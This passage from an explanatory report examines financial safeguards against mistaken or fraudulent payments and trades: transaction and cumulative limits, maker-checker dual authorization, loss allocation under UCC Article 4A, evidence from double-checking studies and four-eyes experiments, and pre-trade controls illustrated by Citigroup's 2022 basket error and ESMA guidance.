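- With both, it is the smallest of *n* × *p*, *k* × *L* and *B*.

For a rolling window, *k* is the time before detection divided by the window's length, rounded up. For a calendar window, *k* can be one higher, as it was for the importer.

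Suppose an account holds $1 million and a faulty program sends the largest payment it can every ten seconds.

| Limits in force | After one payment | After one hour | After three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per transaction | $1,000 | $360,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $5,000 per rolling 24 hours | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Both | $1,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |

A per-transaction limit alone hardly protects an account from a program that pays quickly, since the program can still empty the account in under three hours. Adding a per-transaction limit to a cumulative limit reduces the loss from one mistaken payment, but not the loss over an hour. It also forces a thief to make five payments instead of one, which gives the bank's monitoring more chances to detect the theft.

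The European rules guarantee the customer a limit per day or per transaction, but not both. The daily limit is the better choice for a customer worried about theft.

The calculation also assumes that the program never skips the check. FedNow's check can time out, so *k* × *L* is not a firm maximum for a bank that relies on it alone.

### Higher ceilings for instant payments

Network ceilings have risen mainly because businesses want to make larger payments at any hour. The Clearing House (2024) cited real estate, supply chains, transfers between related companies and large settlements with merchants. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) also points to commercial demand. A low ceiling also makes errors more likely. A company that has to pay $5 million under a $1 million ceiling must either use another system or split the payment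 into five, and each extra instruction could contain a mistake.

Businesses used the higher limit. On Memorial Day, a public holiday in May, RTP carried $2.6 billion in 2025, up from $307.9 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *The Clearing House Says Higher Transaction Limit Drives Holiday Volume Increases*. The value rose more than eightfold, while the number of payments rose by only 29%. In the first quarter of 2026, the network carried $481 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Mastercard. These figures are good evidence of demand, but they don't include fraud, so they don't show whether the higher limit was worth its risks.

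The opposing argument, made by Vladyslav Kolodistyi in an interview in EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026), is that controls which implicitly relied on a settlement delay stop working when money arrives in ten seconds on a Sunday and nobody can recall it on Monday. The preamble to the EU's own regulation supports him. It warns that a payer may be unable to recover money sent through fraud or error, and explains that banks had to reject instant transfers flagged by sanctions screening because they could not investigate within the time allowed. Ten seconds is too short for a person to review a payment, so any human check, including a second approval, has to happen before the bank receives the order.

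The planned EU regulation would require banks to monitor instant transfers for fraud in real time. A bank that failed to do so would have to refund a defrauded customer in full. That gives banks a reason to keep their customers' limits low even where the network allows far more.

FedNow's old ceiling of $1 million per payment did little to prevent theft. A thief with access to a large enough account could already steal $10 million in ten payments, and the new ceiling lets them do it in one. The risk of fraud is therefore a stronger argument against generous default limits for individual customers than against a high ceiling for the network. The ceiling matters more for honest mistakes. If a company means to send $800,000 and types an extra zero, the old ceiling would have blocked the $8 million payment, but now only a lower limit set by the company or its bank will block it.

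## Dual authorization above a set amount

A firm can require a second person to approve any payment above a set amount, such as $1 million. Blocking all such payments would also stop legitimate ones, such as the purchase of a warehouse. Whether the second person stops a bad payment depends mostly on whether they can see something the initiator could not.

### What counts as dual authorization

Dual authorization requires two people to approve the same action, down to the payee and the amount, and either can stop it by refusing. One person with two logins doesn't count, and neither does a manager who approves "this week's invoices" before the clerk has entered them.

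Segregation of duties gives different steps of a process to different people. If one employee of the furniture importer adds suppliers to the accounting software and another pays them, neither can invent a supplier and pay it. But nobody else checks the payment, so the employee making it can still type $400,000 instead of $40,000.

A joint signature requirement is a rule about legal authority. For example, a company's statutes might require two directors to sign a contract before it binds the company. The rule works as dual authorization if both directors read the contract first. But if one director signs a stack of blank checks before going on vacation, every check will end up with two signatures even though only the other director knows what it is for.

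Reviewing a payment after it is made does not count as dual authorization, because the money has already left. An auditor who goes through last month's payments may still find a fraud and deter the next one.

### The maker-checker procedure

Banks call the person who enters a payment the maker and the person who approves it the checker. A typical procedure has six steps.

1. The maker enters the payee, the account number, the amount and the reason, and attaches the invoice.
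2. The software converts the amount into the company's own currency and looks it up in the approval matrix, a table of who must approve which amounts. It removes the maker from the list of possible approvers.
3. The software puts the payment in a queue and locks its details. Nothing goes to the bank yet.
4. The checker logs in separately and compares the payment with the purchase order, the invoice and the supplier's account details on file.
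5. The checker approves the payment or sends it back with a reason. If the maker then changes anything, even one digit of the account number, all earlier approvals lapse.
6. After the last approval, the software checks the limits again, because other payments may have used up the daily total in the meantime. It then releases the payment and records who approved it and when.

The importer's matrix might look like this, with the $25,000 threshold and the $100,000 per-transaction limit from the earlier examples.

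| Instruction | Who enters it | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment up to $25,000 | Clerk | Nobody else |
| Payment over $25,000 and up to $60,000 | Clerk | Finance manager |
| Payment over $60,000 and up to $100,000 | Clerk | Finance manager and managing director |
| Payment over $100,000 | Nobody | Blocked |
| New supplier, or new account number for an old one | Clerk | Finance manager, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file |
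| Change to a limit or to this matrix | Finance manager | Managing director |

The last two rows apply whatever the amount. A thief who replaces a supplier's account number can collect the supplier's usual $40,000 a month without any payment looking unusual. A thief who can edit the matrix can get around its other rows.

The matrix also needs a substitute for each approver. If the only person who can approve a payment is on a plane, somebody will be tempted to use their password. The company also has to test the approval step after every software change, since Bithumb lost its extra approvals in an upgrade.

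### What the second approver needs

The first requirement is that the approver has a separate login, which the maker can neither use nor reset. If the finance manager lends the clerk her password, the clerk can enter both approvals and the software will record them as coming from two people. An administrator who can create users can also get around the rule by creating a second approver.

The checker also needs independent information. A manager who sees only what the clerk typed may notice that $400,000 is a strange amount, but she can't tell that the account number is wrong because she has nothing to compare it with. She should look up the supplier's details herself, since a clerk fooled by a forged invoice will attach it to the payment request as evidence.

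Telling the checker exactly what to compare helps. In a simulation published in 2010 by R. E. White and colleagues and listed by ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs about to go to the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors when the checklist didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% when it did. Similarly, a payment screen could require the manager to type in the amount from the invoice instead of just clicking "approve".

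Checkers often don't have enough time to check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, found that nurses skip double checks for reasons including frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Offices have the same problems. A manager with forty payments to approve ten minutes before the bank's cutoff has fifteen seconds for each.

Finally, the checker must be free to refuse. She should be able to hold a payment without proving it is wrong, and the person who wants it paid shouldn't be able to overrule her. Refusing is hard when the checker is junior to the maker, but even a boss can find checking awkward. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2023) had participants report their own performance on a task, which gave them a chance to cheat for money. Each participant had a leader who could check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often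 as more moral, competent and trustworthy, and invested more money in them in a later game.

A second experiment by Karg and colleagues found this benefit when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense. So people don't seem to resent every check, but a checker can gain goodwill by overlooking cheating for shared gain. A compulsory threshold probably helps, because a manager who has to check every payment above $25,000 isn't accusing anyone by doing so.

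### Who bears the loss

American law gives companies a financial reason to accept dual authorization when their bank offers it. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states enact as their own statutes, governs wire transfers by businesses. If a thief sends a payment order in a customer's name, the bank generally bears the loss. The bank can avoid the loss by proving that the customer authorized the order, but it can rarely prove this because it cannot see who was at the keyboard.

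The bank's better defense is the security procedure it agreed with the customer. The customer bears the loss from an unauthorized order if the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against such orders and the bank accepted the order in good faith, followed the procedure and obeyed any written instructions from the customer. Under the Arizona Legislature's version of the rule, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*, the order then counts as the customer's "whether or not authorized".

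A court decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If the customer turned down a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by orders that pass a weaker one, the court judges the procedure the customer turned down rather than the weaker one. A company can therefore lose its protection by refusing dual authorization.

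This happened to Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for the parties to real estate sales. *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, describes four protections that BancorpSouth offered for online wire transfers.

| Protection | How it worked | Choice's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Each employee had a user name and password | Used it |
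| Device check | Software recognized the employee's computer and asked questions if it was unfamiliar | Used it |
| Daily limit | The bank automatically refused transfers above a total chosen by the customer | Declined |
| Dual control | A payment waited in a queue until a second employee logged in and approved it | Declined, and signed a waiver |

In November 2009 a Choice manager forwarded the bank a warning about thieves who infect computers and steal passwords, and asked whether it could block foreign transfers. The bank replied that it couldn't block only those, and recommended dual control so that a hacker with one employee's password couldn't send a wire. The manager declined again, writing that one employee was often alone in the office and that dual control would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words".

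A Choice employee later fell for such an attack. The virus captured her login and imitated her computer, so it passed both checks Choice used. On 17 March 2010 the thief wired $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus, and attempts to recover it failed.

The Eighth Circuit rejected Choice's argument that a procedure is reasonable only if a person at the bank examines every order for irregularities. It held that a court should consider the size, type and frequency of payments when it judges a procedure, but that the bank doesn't have to screen each order for them. The official comments to Article 4A also say that a procedure need not be the best available, only reasonable for that customer and that bank. Choice bore the whole loss, and the court revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

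Dual control would very likely have prevented the theft, provided the virus hadn't also reached the second employee's computer, but the ruling settles only who pays and doesn't establish this. Choice's objection to dual control was practical, but the payment would have waited in a queue, so the second employee could have approved it later or from another place. A daily limit would have been easier for someone working alone, though a company that regularly pays for houses may have needed a limit above $440,000.

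States have since begun to adopt newer wording. The Minnesota Legislature's *336.4A-202 AUTHORIZED AND VERIFIED PAYMENT ORDERS* requires the bank to prove that it met its own obligations under the procedure. This makes it clearer that the bank isn't responsible for the customer's lapses, such as failing to keep two passwords apart.

### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank payment that was too large by nearly $900 million. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that Citibank had to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. Its loan software, Flexcube, could do this only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To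 keep the principal inside the bank, they then had to direct it to an internal "wash account".

According to the trial court's findings, the maker, who worked for a contractor in India, entered the number of the wash account in a field labeled "principal". Flexcube's instructions said that two other fields, "front" and "fund", needed the number too, but he left them unchanged. The checker, who worked for the same contractor, reviewed the entry and passed it. The final approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, also looked at it and replied that the principal was going to the wash account. All three wrongly believed that filling in one field was enough.

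Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank. The warning didn't show the amount, and the staff already expected money to leave because the bank had to send out the interest.

Citibank discovered the error the next day. It had sent out about $894 million in principal and recovered about $385 million from lenders, according to Midpage (2022), a legal research service. Other lenders kept roughly $500 million, and the trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could, because Revlon owed them the money. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022 because the loan had three years left to run when Citibank sent the money, and the lenders had reason to suspect a mistake.

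A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment as well. A better warning would have shown the total about to leave the bank, which was more than a hundred times the interest due. A hard block could have compared that total with the $7.8 million on the original instruction and stopped the payment, without depending on anyone understanding Flexcube.

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, had another failure of this kind in April 2024. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Both the employee who handled the payment and a second official assigned to check it missed the error. A third employee caught it an hour and a half after the bank processed the payment, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later.

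No money left the bank. In a statement quoted in Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, a Citigroup spokesperson said the error was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts and that a payment of that size could not have gone out. This is easy to believe, since $81 trillion was about 550 times the bank's market value. The second official probably never read the figure, since it is hard to see how anyone could read it and still approve the entry. According to Quartz, the third employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and was not checking the entry itself.

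People can also read the screen carefully and still approve a theft if the screen is wrong. This happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, when several signers all relied on the same false display and thieves took about $1.5 billion.

### Independent and shared errors

A second check is most useful when the two people miss different things. Suppose 100 of the importer's payments in a year contain an error. The clerk rereads every payment and misses 20 of the errors. The manager checks afterwards, and would also miss 20 of the 100 if she checked alone. If her misses are unrelated to the clerk's, only 4 errors get past both of them. If she misses exactly the errors that the clerk missed, all 20 go through.

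In most real cases, two approvers' misses are partly correlated. If each approver misses a share *q* of the errors, the share that both miss is *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical.

| Correlation | Share of the clerk's misses that the manager also misses | Errors paid, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 8 |
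| 0.5 | 60% | 12 |
| 1 | 100% | 20 |

Adding approvers does little to catch errors that look right to everybody. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors are of this kind, like the Revlon payment, and each approver independently misses one in nine of the other 90. One approver then lets through 20 errors, two let through about 11, and three let through about 10. The third approver reads every payment all year to catch about one more error. The company would do better to give the second approver a different source of information, which might reveal some of the 10.

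The same reasoning applies to stolen passwords. If a thief has a 2% chance each year of capturing the clerk's login and an independent 2% chance of capturing the manager's, the chance of getting both is 0.04%. But the clerk and manager may share a computer or open the same infected email. If a thief who has the clerk's login has a 30% chance of also getting the manager's, the chance of getting both rises to 0.6%, fifteen times as high.

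Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs, and studies of how well this works have had mostly disappointing results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. Only one of those three linked double checking to significantly fewer errors. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, by Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, reports one clinical trial, in which errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, a drop of 29%. That is a useful improvement, but if the two checks were independent and each missed 20% of errors, adding the second would have cut errors by 80%.

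One explanation is that the second nurse rarely checks independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required a double check under hospital policy. In 92.5% of the required checks, one nurse "primed" the other by sharing something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had calculated. Only 36 of the 3,563 doses, or 1%, got an independent check.

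The required double checks made no significant difference to errors. The best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study is therefore weak evidence against double checking in general. It is better evidence that requiring two people does not guarantee two checks. For example, a manager who approves a payment while the clerk explains it to her is doing a primed check.

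Independent checks do better in simulations, though not as well as the simple multiplication suggests. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses detected more errors than nurses working alone but still missed many. In a later randomized simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked doses that contained planted errors. A nurse checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking independently caught 77.7%. If each nurse had caught 66.3% and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have caught 89%. The correlation in the formula was therefore about 0.5.

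Some of that shortfall came from social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a shared task. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The second check did not significantly improve detection for these nurses, but it raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5% for experienced nurses.

Loafing can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose the importer's clerk, knowing that the manager will look, misses 40% of errors instead of 20%. If the manager trusts the clerk and misses half of what remains, 20 of the 100 errors still go through, as many as when a careful clerk worked alone.

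Some researchers would drop the rule for this reason. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* presents their argument and cites a hospital that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. The hospital recorded no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay among 4,417 children over 40 months.

I would not apply that conclusion directly to payments, because a nurse's double check guards against mistakes, whereas a payment may come from a thief who has the clerk's password. An inattentive manager might well approve the thief's payment, but dual authorization at least gives her a chance to wonder why nobody mentioned it.

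The hospital evidence supports checking fewer things more carefully. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that the rules didn't require them to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Those nurses may have been more careful in other ways, so the check may not account for the whole difference. Still, the figures fit the idea behind an approval threshold, which is to reserve the second person's attention for the payments that matter most.

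### Whether two people are more honest than one

Companies also use dual authorization to guard against dishonest staff. The usual argument is that a thief needs an accomplice, who may refuse or report the plan. If one official in four would take a bribe, and two officials must agree independently, about one deal in sixteen should succeed.

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich and found the opposite. One participant, the briber, could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the offer, keep the money and do nothing, or keep it and pay 4 units to deliver a favor worth 16 to the briber. The favor cost the public 24 units, which the experimenter took from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played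 together for ten rounds.

In some groups, two officials had to decide jointly. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they disagreed again, they had a minute to exchange messages. If they still couldn't agree, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

| Who decided | Successful corrupt deals | Average bribe offered |
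|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 units |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 3.6 units |
| Two officials, splitting the bribe | 42% | 4.2 units |

The briber and the official must trust each other, since neither can go to court if the other cheats. Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at seeing that cooperation would earn them more over ten rounds. In their messages to each other, arguments about profit displaced concern for the public. Pairs were especially willing to deliver the favor for large bribes, and slightly less willing than individuals for small ones.

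Other experiments are less alarming but also show little benefit. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) instead required two people on the briber's side to agree. Pairs offered as much as individuals when they played once, but less when the game was repeated.

Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, ran a simpler test with more than 860 students and finance professionals. A participant playing a robber could take any share, in steps of 10%, of the money that the experimenters had given to 16 other people. Each robber decided once alone and once with a partner. Partners could discuss the decision by text chat and had to agree on it. Deciding alone, students took 69.0% and finance professionals took 64.1%. The share that pairs took did not differ significantly from the share that individuals took in either group.

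These experiments differ from an office because the second person shared fully in the gain, nobody in the robber game could be punished, and Schikora represented the risk of being caught only as a fixed cost. A finance manager who approves a clerk's fraudulent payment usually gets nothing from it and may lose her job. The results apply more closely to a trading desk whose members share a bonus, or to two executives who both want a deal to go through. In those cases the second approver should come from a department that gains nothing from the payment. Schikora's officials also had ten rounds with the same briber to build trust, which is a reason to change the approver from time to time.

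## Pre-trade limits on single orders and baskets

A trading desk can't have a second person read every order, because its algorithms may send hundreds a second. The law instead requires trading firms to check orders automatically before they reach the market. Each check compares one feature of an order with a limit, so a firm needs several checks. In 2022, Citigroup lacked a limit on the total value of a basket, a group of orders that a trader sends together.

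### The checks the law requires

In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which regulators usually call RTS 6, sets out the rules for firms that trade by algorithm. Its Article 15, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires five checks.

- A price collar blocks or cancels an order whose price is outside a set range. The firm must apply it to each order and also over a period of time.
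- A maximum order value blocks an order worth more than a set amount of money.
- A maximum order volume blocks an order for more than a set number of shares or contracts.
- A message limit caps the number of instructions to place, change or cancel orders that a firm can send to an exchange.
- An execution throttle counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number, the system shuts down until a designated employee turns it back on.

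The article gives no figures, so each firm chooses its own.

The American counterpart is Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. One part of the rule limits a broker's total exposure. To catch mistakes, clause (c)(1)(ii) requires controls reasonably designed to reject orders that look like duplicates or that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period.

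The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a trader who wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. As with Mizuho's J-Com order, swapping the figures leaves the order's total value unchanged, so a limit on value won't catch the mistake. A limit on the number of shares won't catch it either, because the order is for only two. A price collar would block the order, because the price is a thousand times too high.

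Some brokers told the SEC that the duplicate check would be hard to set and might reject repeat orders that customers intended. The SEC kept the check but said that brokers should take account of a customer's trading patterns and order history. A customer who buys 500 shares every ten minutes is probably spreading out a large purchase, while one who trades once a month and sends two identical orders within a second has probably clicked twice by mistake.

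The American rule covers orders typed by a person as well as those generated by a program. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker can rely on manual checks only if no electronic system is involved before the trade, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person.

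### Errors that get past a single check

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | A price of $2,000 for a $2 share | The right price for 100 times too many shares |
| Maximum value | An extra zero on a large order | An extra zero on a small order |
| Maximum volume | 610,000 shares instead of one | Too many shares in a company with a high share price |
| Message limit | A program that sends hundreds of orders a second | One enormous order |
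| Execution throttle | A strategy that keeps restarting | A strategy that goes wrong on its first run |
| Duplicate check | The same order sent twice | A repeat order for a slightly different quantity |

If one check fails, another may catch the mistake, provided nobody switches it off. On 20 August 2013 the investment bank Goldman Sachs sent exchanges about 16,000 mispriced orders for options, which give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. The SEC found that Goldman's price checks were unreasonably wide before the market opened. Ranges like those it used during regular hours would have caught thousands of orders priced at $1. Goldman also had blocks that stopped outgoing messages when there were too many, but an employee lifted several. He believed he had the authority, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015).

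Within minutes of the opening, Goldman had traded options on 150 million shares. It faced a potential loss of $500 million, which cancellations and price adjustments reduced to about $38 million, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

An order of reasonable size can also cause trouble if it reaches the market too quickly. *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* describes a trader who feared, shortly before the close, that part of a 400,000-share order in Anadarko Petroleum was stuck in the firm's system. The trader entered a new order to sell 150,000 shares and set the algorithm to trade aggressively. In the last second of trading, the share price fell from $90.24 to one cent.

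The first order was about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, the number of shares that change hands in a typical day. The second was therefore less than 5%, which few size limits would block. A price collar could have stopped the sales once the price had fallen a few percent, but only if it measured the fall from the right starting price. If a collar allows each child order to trade up to 1% below the latest price, 69 consecutive child orders can halve the price without any of them breaching it. It is better to compare later child orders with the market price when the first one went out, as FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator, recommends in its *Market Access Rule*.

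### The mistaken basket at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London desk to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. A trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system and typed 58 million as the number of index units. At $7,684.40 a unit, the order was for hundreds of billions of dollars of shares.

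The trader did check the amount, in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price from an outside data feed. According to the FCA, the feed was unavailable and the system used a price of −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million, and a minus sign is unlikely to have looked odd on a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

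At 08:56 a box opened with 711 warnings, a mix of hard and soft blocks. Only 18 were visible without scrolling. The box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader pressed the first without scrolling. The PRA notes that the soft block on the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. Seeing it wouldn't have helped much, because the system couldn't calculate the total without the data feed, and the warning gave no figure.

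After the hard blocks had removed 58 orders, a final box prompted the trader to confirm the remaining 291, this time showing the correct total of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", even though the total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The algorithm began selling at 08:56:40. Within five minutes, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. Citigroup's monitoring staff phoned the firm's trading desks and searched the news for the cause, not realizing that it might be one of their own orders. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a sold position of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a bought position of $1.075 billion.

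The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30. The $1.4 billion of shares already sold was 24 times the intended amount. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two British regulators later fined it a total of £61.6 million.

### A limit on the whole basket

Citigroup's hard block of $2 billion applied to each order separately. Under a per-order limit, a basket can be worth up to the limit multiplied by the number of orders, so a basket of 349 orders could be worth up to $698 billion without breaching Citigroup's limit.

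The mistaken basket was worth $444 billion, an average of $1.27 billion per order. If all the orders had been the same size, the $2 billion limit wouldn't have stopped any of them. It stopped some only because a share index holds much more of some companies than of others.

A basket limit adds up the orders and compares the total with one maximum, so it can catch a mistake spread across hundreds of companies. The FCA calls a hard block of this kind the primary control against entering a basket of the wrong size. Citigroup's New York desk introduced one in May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion, but the firm hadn't added it to the London version of the same software.

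London also lacked a hard block based on average daily volume for orders that went through the algorithm, although it had one for orders sent straight to an exchange. That limit was 95% of a day's volume, and the FCA found that it would have stopped every order in the basket. A volume-based limit is lower for companies whose shares trade less. If a company's shares trade $20 million a day, the limit is $19 million, whereas a flat limit of $2 billion would allow an order worth 100 days' trading. But a volume-based limit on each order doesn't cap the basket's total value, because a basket containing 90% of a day's volume in each of 349 companies would pass.

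Within two weeks of the mistake, Citigroup had changed four controls.

| Control in London | On 2 May 2022 | By 13 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | Soft block at $100 million | Hard block at $4 billion added |
| Value of each order | Hard block at $2 billion | Hard block at $250 million |
| Order size compared with daily volume, for orders sent through the algorithm | Soft block at 30% | Hard block at 95% added |
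| Price movement that suspends trading in a stock | 15% | 5% |

The new limit on each order would still let 349 orders total $87 billion, so the basket limit matters more. At $4 billion, the basket limit will catch almost any repeat of this mistake. Typing a dollar amount into the units field multiplies the order by more than 7,000, which pushes any intended amount above about $520,000 over the limit. Ordinary typing errors are harder to catch. An extra zero would turn $58 million into $580 million, still well below $4 billion. Only the soft block at $100 million would apply to that total, and the trader could dismiss it.

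### Parent and child orders

Algorithms create a similar problem when they split a parent order into child orders. Suppose a firm limits child orders to $100,000, and a trader wants to buy 100,000 shares at $50 each. The algorithm buys 1,000 shares at a time, so each child order is worth $50,000. If the trader types 10 million shares by mistake, the parent order is worth $500 million, but every child order is still worth $50,000 and is within the limit.

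ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses this problem. In 2024, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls to follow up on a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in 2022, which Citigroup's orders had apparently set off. Most firms had such controls, but their practices varied and weren't always robust. The briefing is non-binding guidance, although national regulators are likely to use it when they inspect firms.

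ESMA expects firms to limit the value or volume of both parent and child orders, and to compare the running total of the child orders with the size of the parent. The limit on the parent would catch the order for 10 million shares. The limit on child orders would catch an algorithm that splits the order wrongly and tries to buy 50,000 shares at once. Comparing the running total with the parent would catch an algorithm that is stuck in a loop and keeps sending correctly sized child orders after it has bought all 100,000 shares.

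Like a running total of payments, this one has to include orders still in progress. A new child order should pass only if

*f* + *o* + *c* ≤ *P*

where *f* is the number of shares already bought, *o* the number in open child orders, *c* the number in the new order, and *P* the size of the parent. Suppose the algorithm has bought 60,000 shares, has open orders for 30,000, and tries to order another 20,000. The total would be 110,000, so the firm should block the new order. If the program counted only completed purchases, it would get 80,000 and let the order through. *Pre-trade controls on order entry* accordingly requires a firm to count every order as soon as it sends it.

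A firm should also keep this count outside the algorithm. If the algorithm is looping because its own count of purchases is wrong, a check that uses that count will also fail.

### Who may lift a hard block

ESMA says firms trading by algorithm must have hard blocks, and it also strongly recommends soft blocks. Soft blocks should have lower thresholds, so the trader gets a warning before an order reaches the hard limit. The staff who monitor trading should see the warnings too, particularly when one trader sets off several. The firm must check orders of every size and can't rely only on the exchange's checks.

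Traders shouldn't be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Any change to the limit should involve the risk management and compliance departments. The head of the trading desk doesn't count as an independent check on the desk's traders, and ESMA says the IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge traders.

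According to the PRA, Citigroup's derivatives traders changed the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, without the required approval. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit. The traders didn't know they needed approval, which suggests that the software never prompted them for it. If traders can edit a limit at any time, it works as a soft block.

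Traders also can't get around a hard block by splitting the order. Citigroup's staff split a purchase in 2018 because of an exchange's limit on single orders, and firms normally handle such limits by splitting orders. But splitting the purchase to get past the firm's own hard block would have defeated the block's purpose.

Some blocked orders are valid, and Article 15 makes an exception for them. Much like dual authorization above a threshold, this exception lets one trade through without raising the limit for the next.

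### Testing and recalibration

Even a well-chosen limit gives no protection if the software stops applying it. In January 2021 Citigroup's trading business asked its technology team to turn off some checks in the program that routes orders, because another system already performed them. According to the PRA, a software bug caused this change to also disable the router's checks on duplicate child orders, volume and price.

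Nobody noticed until May, when Citigroup began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's IT staff had cancelled the parent order by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the check that would have raised one was off.

ESMA wants firms to test their controls before using them, after any major change to the algorithm that contains them, and after an incident or market upheaval that might have made them ineffective. It also considers it good practice to test after every recalibration. A firm can test most limits by sending an order just above the limit through a copy of the system and checking that the system rejects it. It should send the order through the whole chain of programs, because the PRA criticized Citigroup for testing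 its systems only one at a time.

Limits also go out of date. In March 2020 Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend trading in a stock from 5% to 15%, because the pandemic had made markets unusually volatile. That was sensible, since a 5% limit might have interrupted a lot of normal trading, but nobody reviewed the change for 26 months. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA says a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. The index fell by only about 4%, so most shares probably never came close to 15%.

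ESMA asks firms to recalibrate their limits periodically, and more often where prices, trading volumes or the algorithm's trading signals are likely to change. FINRA faults firms that don't make sure temporary increases in credit and capital limits are reversed, and the same reasoning applies to a price control. An expiry date is the simplest safeguard for a temporary change. If Citigroup's 15% limit had expired after three months, somebody would have had to justify it again to keep it.

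ESMA says firms should also record how often each control is triggered and use the figures when they review their limits. A limit that stops fifty valid orders a week is probably too low. A count of zero is harder to interpret, because there may have been no mistakes, the limit may be too high, or the control may be switched off. A sudden drop to zero after a software update would be a good reason to test the control.

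### Warnings and blocked valid orders

Hard blocks also stop valid orders. If a block delays a valid $5 billion hedge by ten minutes and the market moves 0.1% in the meantime, the firm gains or loses $5 million by accident. Citigroup's $2.7 million loss in 2018 began when an exchange rejected two valid orders. Firms therefore have a reason to set hard blocks very high.

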